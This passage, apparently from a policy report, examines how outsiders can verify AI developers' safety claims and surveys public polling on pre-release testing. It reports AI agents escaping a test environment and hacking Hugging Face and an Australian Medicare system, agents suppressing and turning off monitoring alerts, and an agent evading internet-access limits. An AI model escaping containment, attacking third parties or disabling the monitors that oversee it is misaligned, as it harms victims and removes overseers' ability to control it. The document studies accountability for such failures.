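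Outsiders can check a specific promise about conduct by comparing it with what the company did. If a company promises to publish a safety framework by a certain date, anyone can see whether it did. A promise to "empower" safety staff is too vague to check this way, because almost any action could count as keeping it. Conditional promises are also harder to judge. A pledge to pause if safeguards prove inadequate requires nothing of the company until they do, so a company may go years without breaking it only because the condition was never met.

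Only someone with inside access can confirm a developer's description of its internal practices, such as a statement that staff monitor every experiment. That could be an employee, an independent evaluator, or a court that can demand documents. But an accident can show outsiders that such a description is false. The public therefore hears more about failures than successes, and a company with no known failures may have been careful or lucky, or may not have disclosed its failures.

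Forecasts of risk are the hardest safety claims to check. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and a critic puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe occurs, the developer gave that outcome a 99% chance and the critic gave it 90%. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the developer's only about a 52% chance of being right.

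Reviewers have to examine the argument for a forecast instead of waiting for the outcome. METR (2026) did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which assessed the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR published its original review and an updated one, explained how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. This is useful because readers can see how a forecast changed around an outside review, but it can't show that the forecast is right.

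### The White House and Seoul commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the commitments the Biden White House brokered in 2023. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside red teams, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for answers. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

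The average company met 53% of the 30 criteria. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the others scored more than two-thirds.)

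A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. A developer may have excellent security and a good reason not to describe it. In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also averaged 92% for labeling AI-made sound and images, partly because those that make neither got full marks. The scores measure how much good practice a company has shown the public, but we can't tell from them whether the commitments caused it, since a company like OpenAI might have hired red teams anyway.

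At Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, a promise that is much easier to check. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not done so about 18 months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, did publish theirs.

It is less clear what developers' safety frameworks commit them to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers said might be natural in such a young field. More worrying, they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterward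 whether it kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for hiring outsiders to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews.

Developers have also reported on their own progress. Before a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its progress since the earlier summits, which cited its Preparedness Framework among other things, and said it remained committed to keeping its promises. An update like this can show that a document exists, but readers still have to take the company's word that its staff follow it.

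### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes grades for leading developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

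| Developer | White House criteria met by end of 2024 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Google | 77% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | D- |
| xAI | Not a signatory | F |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | F |

OpenAI's grade slipped from a C+ in the previous edition. Every company did badly on what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The graders called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

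The panel included well-known academics, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe, a policy position that a careful developer could reasonably disagree with. A panel chosen by the industry might have been more lenient, but it probably could not have given good marks to companies with no published safety framework.

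Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index didn't suit its approach because it makes open models (*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). The objection is partly fair, since a developer can't take some precautions, such as monitoring customers, once people run the model themselves. But a company that makes open models can still publish a safety framework and answer the institute's survey, and Mistral did neither. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer the survey either.

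The index's main weakness as a test of honesty is that the institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked another company from a test environment. OpenAI led the index on risk assessment because it tested broadly and used outside testers, but its high grade for testing models evidently didn't mean it could contain them. This is only one case, though, and a developer that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong.

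### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. This was an unusually strong promise, because keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice when the company was under the most pressure to break it. It was also easy to make at the time, when Anthropic's models were well short of the most dangerous thresholds.

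Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relied more on published plans and regular risk reports.

Competition is a serious argument for the change, because a careful developer that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, before 2026. A pledge that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead gives the least protection in a close race. The Safety Index's graders urged Anthropic to reverse the decision.

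Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the graders' finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. Around the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but the Future of Life Institute pointed out that they attached heavy conditions. Several leading companies, including some in China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first.

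Anthropic did later pause some of its work on its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. (A training environment is a simulated setting where a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success.) A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems.

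These steps are mixed evidence of Anthropic's trustworthiness. Anthropic was honest about the change, since it published the new policy instead of quietly ignoring the old one. But people who had relied on the promise, perhaps including employees who joined because of it, learned that Anthropic would rewrite its rules when they became too burdensome. The August pause is some evidence of good motives, because the policy no longer clearly required it and it must have delayed the company's work. But the pause was much narrower than the 2023 promise to stop before running a risk Anthropic couldn't control. It covered only some training, lasted weeks, and came after things had gone wrong. A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic takes visible problems seriously, but that its long-term promises describe what it currently intends and may change.

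### What the incidents tested

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day.

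OpenAI seems to have been fairly honest about the incident, since it took only a day to admit something very embarrassing. But it appears to have handled its agents badly, because hundreds of them had been attacking another company for more than two days when OpenAI found out from the victim.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments strong enough to hold them. It alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. Missing the signs would mean that OpenAI monitored its models poorly, but ignoring them would mean that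 it knew its assurances were false.

No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major developer has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated test environments and more money for catching misbehavior quickly.

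The state also says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret, because an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page and one breaking into a database might each count once, and a company with better monitoring will record more cases. A description of each case would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the state alleges that OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about all of them.

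OpenAI disclosed that its models had also caused problems in outside evaluations run by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Irregular, a security company that had intended its tests to be cut off from the internet. In both cases the models had weaker safeguards than the versions customers use, so the incidents don't directly refute claims about released products. But they do suggest that having independent experts run the tests isn't enough to contain a dangerous model.

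An Australian case is a harder test of OpenAI's openness. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a government system for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not report it to the Australian government until September 10, so it had known for at least 10 days and possibly as many as 40. The government went more than two months without knowing about the intrusion.

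A company needs time to find out what happened, and a hasty report can be wrong. But a government can't check its records or close the gap until somebody tells it the gap exists. The deadlines in the California and New York laws wouldn't solve this, because they cover reports to the state, and a developer could meet them without promptly telling a foreign victim.

Anadolu Agency reported that when Anthropic announced three break-ins on July 30, the earliest dated back to April. The company had therefore been making claims about its testing for about three months while at least one serious failure remained undisclosed or unnoticed. How long Anthropic had known about it is unclear from these dates.

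Developers have also disclosed problems that nobody else could have found. In early October, OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. The disclosure weakens OpenAI's earlier assurances about monitoring but makes its current reports somewhat more believable. California then cited the finding in its lawsuit. If companies learn that candor mainly helps the people suing them, they may disclose less, which is a good reason to require incident reporting.

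### Pauses and a canceled release

OpenAI has also delayed or stopped work on its own models. According to its post *Path to Astra*, in August 2026 it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in training got around the company's limits on internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and the Press Trust of India reported that it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

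The pauses, like the scrapped release, are evidence that OpenAI will make some sacrifices for safety. The September incident suggests that its monitoring had improved, since the company dealt with the problem and reported it within days.

The same events give less reason to trust the safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August because it thought it had done enough, but just over three weeks later another agent got past its controls. After the second pause, the company said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and in November it released GPT-6.2. Outsiders can see that OpenAI paused and resumed, but not whether it fixed the cause of the problem before resuming.

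### Outside investigators

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at the company at first and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

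Still, the researchers could look at internal records, and they were open about the weaknesses of their work. But six days isn't long enough to confirm a general claim, for example that OpenAI now contains its models properly.

In September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies to give them longer access, and Anthropic pledged to do this on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose what access they had been given, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depended on their findings.

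Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported on the negotiations that followed, citing two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said it wanted to remove only confidential information, and that evaluators could reveal whether it had made major cuts.

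Anthropic has come closer to keeping its word. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not meet the letter's condition about other business.

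OpenAI's program began a month later and is more limited. It comprises four assessors, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).
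- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of six weeks.

Critics say OpenAI's new safety program isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind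 of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but agreed that the program falls short of the pledge.

The restriction on conversations matters more because OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from the people best placed to tell them when a company's account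 of itself is wrong.

Some promises are easier to enforce. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that state attorneys general obtained commitments about safety decisions from OpenAI when it restructured, and argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for the Hugging Face attack. Unlike an evaluator, a state can sue for documents a company would prefer not to share.

Evaluators who depend on the company's permission can at least tell the public what they weren't allowed to see. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. That should help readers tell problems Apollo looked for and didn't find from problems it had no chance to look for. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also proposes that evaluators start with a developer's specific safety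 claims and try to verify or falsify each one. OpenAI's claim that its monitors now notice when an agent escapes would be an obvious one to start with.

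## Which safeguards the public wants before release, and how firmly

Most Americans want someone other than the developer to test an AI model before its release, and most Britons say they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe. Only a minority of Americans want AI development to stop in the meantime.

These preferences have lasted for several years and persist under most changes in question wording. But majorities of 80% or more tend to come from questions that offer a weak alternative or mention a drawback that few people mind. Pollsters have seldom asked, for example, whether people would still want safeguards that delayed a new medicine.

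### Rules before release and rules in general

Some polls that supporters of testing cite are about regulation in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Someone could answer "too little" because she wants labels on AI-made pictures, yet have no view on what should happen before a release.

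From September 24 to 27, 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 American adults about a more specific rule. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question left open whether developers would have to meet the standards before release or only once a model was in use.

In Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The shares add up to 157%, so many people wanted more than one tester. The Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for testing.

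*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026, by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation and so has an interest in the results. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support and 13% opposition, with 72% support among both Democrats and Republicans. A formal review process before release had 65% support, and federal testing for national security had 59%. The respondents came from opt-in panels, and the margin of error was 4.2 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 540.

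The highest support for a safeguard before release comes from a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, conducted on January 16–17, 2025, for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Time's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* reports that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and 71% supported licensing.

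Support for licensing, which would enforce the requirement to prove safety, was 16 points lower than support for the requirement itself. At least 16% of respondents therefore supported requiring proof but not licensing, perhaps because they associate licensing with paperwork and officials. Legislators have to choose how to enforce the requirement, so the lower figure may be a better guide to support for the law.

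In another British YouGov poll, a much lower share, 42%, chose independent audits before deployment. YouGov ran the poll in August 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI models, and asked what rules should be in place to prevent such incidents. Legal liability for damage had 64% support, stricter government regulation of testing 61%, and industry self-regulation 24%.

Support for checks before release probably did not halve after a summer of bad news. Respondents to the August poll seem to have picked measures from a list, and the four shares add up to 191%. Someone who picked liability and stricter regulation may therefore have felt that those two covered the problem. The 87% is the share who accept proof of safety when a pollster suggests it, while the 42% is closer to the share who consider an independent audit one of the main remedies.

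| Poll | Safeguard | Before release? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, Britain, January 2025 | Law requiring developers to prove safety | Yes | 87% |
| Quinnipiac University, US, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if slower | Not stated | 86% |
| Vigers and Lall, US, 2025 | Safety tests by independent experts | Yes | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | Mandatory safety testing | Yes | 71% |
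| Annenberg Public Policy Center, US, early 2026 | More regulation than at present | Not stated | 65% |
| YouGov, Britain, August 2026 | Independent audits, from a list of measures | Yes | 42% |

### Stop, slow down or carry on

Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report on the poll, 14% preferred the present pace and 5% wanted to speed up.

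An advocate could accurately report either that 77% of Americans want to stop or slow AI, or that 61% want it to continue at the present pace or a slower one. Both figures include the 47% who want development to continue, but with more caution.

Public support for a halt looks much larger when pollsters don't offer mandatory safety standards as an alternative. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

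Support for banning a local data center also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. Many people who choose a ban in a poll are apparently doing so to reject the alternative.

The September poll by CBS News and YouGov found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to slow down, thought the country needed it in order to compete, and expected it to help medicine. Some advocates' summaries of public opinion are therefore misleading. For example, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote in an April memo that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment".

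Opinion about the pace of AI has been fairly steady. Axios reported that 72% of voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May 2026 that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, while Pew and AP-NORC found 63% and 64% the same year. The questions differ, so these figures can't show a trend, but a passing scare would be unlikely to produce similar results for three years.

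### Safeguards now or later

People who want safeguards may still be content to wait until a danger is closer. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about timing directly, though on the unusual subject of AI that has its own experiences, such as seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure and pain. Most respondents thought it unlikely that such systems existed yet.

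The researchers surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The adults came from Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and party. The AI researchers had published in leading venues in 2022, and only 6.2% of those who received an invitation took part. The survey had 14 statements about what developers and governments should do and about the risks and benefits of AI. Each respondent rated a random seven of them from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2).

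| Statement | Public, mean | Public, agree | AI researchers, mean | AI researchers, agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 1.43 | 85% | 0.79 | 68% |
| Developers should implement safeguards once such systems exist or soon will | 0.61 | 60% | 0.16 | 50% |
| Developers should never implement safeguards | −1.36 | 6% | −1.17 | 11% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 0.81 | 66% | −0.09 | 41% |
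| Governments should pass regulation once such systems exist or soon will | 0.01 | 40% | −0.10 | 38% |

The public clearly preferred early action from both developers and government. The researchers also wanted developers to start early, but were evenly divided about early regulation. Both groups wanted safeguards from developers more than they wanted laws. This difference matters when citing the 85%, because the statement didn't say that anyone should force developers to act.

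Agreement with the second statement is hard to interpret. Since 85% agreed with safeguards now and 60% with safeguards later, at least about 44% would probably have agreed with both if they had seen both. Some may have meant that developers should have safeguards at every stage, in which case 60% overstates how many people would be content to wait.

The study also has limited bearing on ordinary safety claims. The phrase "once such systems exist" doesn't refer to the release of a particular model, and the statement left unclear whether the safeguards would protect people or the AI. A better test would be to describe a model that can find flaws in hospital software and ask people whether the developer should have to prove that its protections work before release, after the first incident, or never.

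### What people would give up

Pollsters often test how firmly people hold an opinion by mentioning a downside. Quinnipiac asked about standards "even if it slows down AI development". In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

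But slower development isn't much of a drawback to the nearly two-thirds of Americans who already think AI is moving too fast. They may read "even if it slows down AI development" as a second benefit. Gallup's wording also slightly favored the rules because it asked about maintaining them, and people often prefer to keep what they think they already have. In 2025, the United States had few binding AI safety rules to maintain.

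A harder question would ask whether people still support a safety test when it delays something they want. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. A pollster could tell one random group of respondents that a safety test would delay a new cancer treatment by a month, tell a second group that the delay would be a year, and not mention delay to a third. If support for the test stayed near 70% in all three groups, that would be much better evidence of firmness than another poll showing 86% support.

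American opponents of strict rules cite competition with China more than any other drawback, and several pollsters have tested this argument. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that about eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question didn't specify that careful development would make the United States lose its lead, so voters could choose caution and assume that the country would stay ahead anyway.

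Change Research made the tradeoff more explicit in its April 3–7, 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead in AI. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it, though they were more opposed than Democrats or independents.

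Americans care about leading other countries in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, almost the same share as wanted to maintain safety rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, but 81% prioritized safety over staying ahead. The AP-NORC poll found a similar order of priorities. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that slightly less than half of adults rated competition with China as highly important for government policy on AI, compared with about eight in ten for human control of AI.

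Opponents of safeguards do better when they present China as a danger. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found in 2024 that a plurality of Americans thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. It concluded that the threat from China can weaken support for restrictions, although only a minority favored rapid development. The other questions present safety as a reason for rules and China as a reason against them, but this one presents China as a safety risk, so a voter who puts safety first could go either way. A campaign against testing requirements would probably use this argument, and voters might find it more persuasive than a warning about slower innovation.

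### Agreement bias and opposing arguments

The Future of Life Institute's survey shows that people readily approve of policies that conflict. Respondents rated several approaches to AI separately, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported the pause. Rules like those for medicines and rules like those for software each had at least as much support as the pause, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both, even though a new medicine needs approval before sale and most software doesn't. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some of them must have supported both.

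Question order can add to this. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published, includes an American version of the question about proof before release. In the published results, that question comes right after one about whether AI could soon be used to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail people. A respondent who has just thought about nuclear weapons is likely to want proof of safety.

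Agreement bias can't explain all of the public's support for safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, majorities chose government oversight even when they had to pick between two options. The three agree/disagree statements did have the most support, however. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

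| Choice offered | For oversight | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

In the survey, 65% supported a formal review process before release when asked about it on its own, and 68% chose a formal review like the one for new drugs over a lighter approach. The wording differed, so the comparison is rough, but if agreement bias were producing the majority, support should have fallen sharply once people could choose an alternative.

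The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but that is hard to accept for the first choice. The standards would stop AI from helping to make biological weapons, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal use to users. Hardly anyone in the American debate defends that alternative, and even companies that oppose new laws accept some controls. The standards' 70-point lead shrank to 38 points when the alternative was company-led standards, which are much closer to what supporters of self-regulation want, so the 62% is the most useful figure in the survey for judging their position.

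None of these choices offered the main compromise that legislators have adopted, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents but not to get approval before a release. A voter who would be happy with that had to choose between more government involvement than she wanted and less. Her answer would count as support for oversight, but not necessarily for a regulator who can block a release.

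Some surveys present arguments on both sides before asking people for their position. In a Future of Life Institute survey, respondents read a description of AI that matches human experts, then rated reasons for and against developing it. Majorities accepted both kinds of reason. Given a range of positions, 56% chose either never developing such AI or developing it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. This result is better evidence than answers to a single agree/disagree question, because respondents had considered the benefits first.

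The Program for Public Consultation (2025) also briefed its respondents, first on AI's positive results and then on its possible dangers, such as criminals using it to attack energy grids. A briefing helps people who have never thought about a policy give a considered answer. But it also makes them less typical of voters, most of whom will never read one, and its writers choose which arguments respondents see.

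Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to support strong regulation, which might be another sign that this support is firm. But the knowledge test partly measured worry, because two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who keeps up with bad news about AI would score well and also be more likely to want rules.

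The AI Policy Institute's results for young people should be read with similar caution. It found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Only 50% of the younger group preferred required review to voluntary review. AP-NORC, which recruits its panel at random, found that people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people 60 and over. The two polls asked different questions, but the institute's reliance on volunteers may also have contributed to the discrepancy.

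### Large majorities on an issue that few people vote on

Since AI ranks low among voters' priorities, many people who want safeguards have probably never had to defend that opinion. Background checks on gun sales show what can happen when people do. National polls have long found that more than eight in ten Americans support checks on nearly all gun sales, but in a 2016 referendum in Maine, 52% voted against a version of this policy after a campaign in which both sides advertised. Voters had to judge a particular law, with its exceptions and penalties, and they had heard the arguments against it.

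Voters might also reject a referendum on testing AI models. A rule about what OpenAI must show a regulator would lack the local appeal of the data center limits that voters approved in November 2026, and the industry could spend heavily against it.

Partisanship could also weaken the majority. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump, and AI regulation had the highest share of people who said "about the same" (24%). Many voters apparently don't yet see AI regulation as a partisan issue, so some may change their minds once party leaders take sides. By October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

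Republican support for AI regulation does not appear to have collapsed since Trump opposed it, though the evidence comes from different polls. In early 2026, 53% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little, and 54% said so in the October ABC poll, after Trump had argued against slowing AI down. The AI Policy Institute found that only 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI, compared with 16% of all voters.

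With majorities this large and bipartisan, a legislator who votes for required safety tests is unlikely to anger many constituents. But they may not notice if she votes against the tests, and an AI company certainly will. The polls don't settle who should run the tests, how long they may take or what happens when a model fails, and most of the questions didn't mention a power to stop a release.

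## Whether trust in developers lowers the demand for safeguards

Most Americans distrust AI developers, and most want someone else to test AI models before release. The evidence only partly supports the idea that they want the tests because they distrust the developers. Americans who trust AI companies are less inclined to slow AI down, but trust in companies seems to make little difference to whether people want AI regulated at all. Companies might therefore do little to weaken support for regulation by winning people's trust.

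### What more trust should do

The more someone trusts developers to reduce the risk from AI, the less reason she has to want a law that would reduce it further. Suppose she thinks there is a risk *r* that AI will do serious harm if developers take no precautions, and that developers will remove a share *h* of that risk. The remaining risk is *r*(1 − *h*). If *r* is 20%, the remaining risk is 2% when *h* is 0.9 and 10% when *h* is 0.5. A law that halved the remaining risk would lower it by 1 percentage point in the first case and 5 points in the second.

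How worried a person is also matters. A man who puts the risk *r* at 60% and trusts developers to remove 90% of it still expects a 6% risk. His neighbor, who puts *r* at 10% and thinks developers will remove only half of it, expects 5%. The man trusts developers far more than his neighbor does but has slightly more reason to want rules.

A rival theory predicts that trust in developers and support for rules will rise together, because some people trust institutions in general, including both companies and the officials who would write and enforce the rules. If rules would remove a share *g* of the remaining risk, *r*(1 − *h*), they would lower the total by *r*(1 − *h*)*g*.

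For example, suppose a skeptic and a truster both put *r* at 20%. The skeptic expects developers to remove 50% of the risk and rules to remove 30% of the rest, so rules would lower the risk by 3 points (10% × 0.3). The truster expects developers to remove 70% and rules to remove 60% of the rest, so rules would lower it by 3.6 points (6% × 0.6). The truster has more reason to want rules, because her extra confidence in government outweighs her extra confidence in developers.

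### Americans who trust AI companies

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the expected link between trust in developers and lower demand for safeguards. It used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, recruited from online panels to match the census on age, education, income and other traits. The study measured trust in AI companies by averaging answers to three questions: how far respondents trusted the companies, whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought the creators of an AI could control all its current and future versions.

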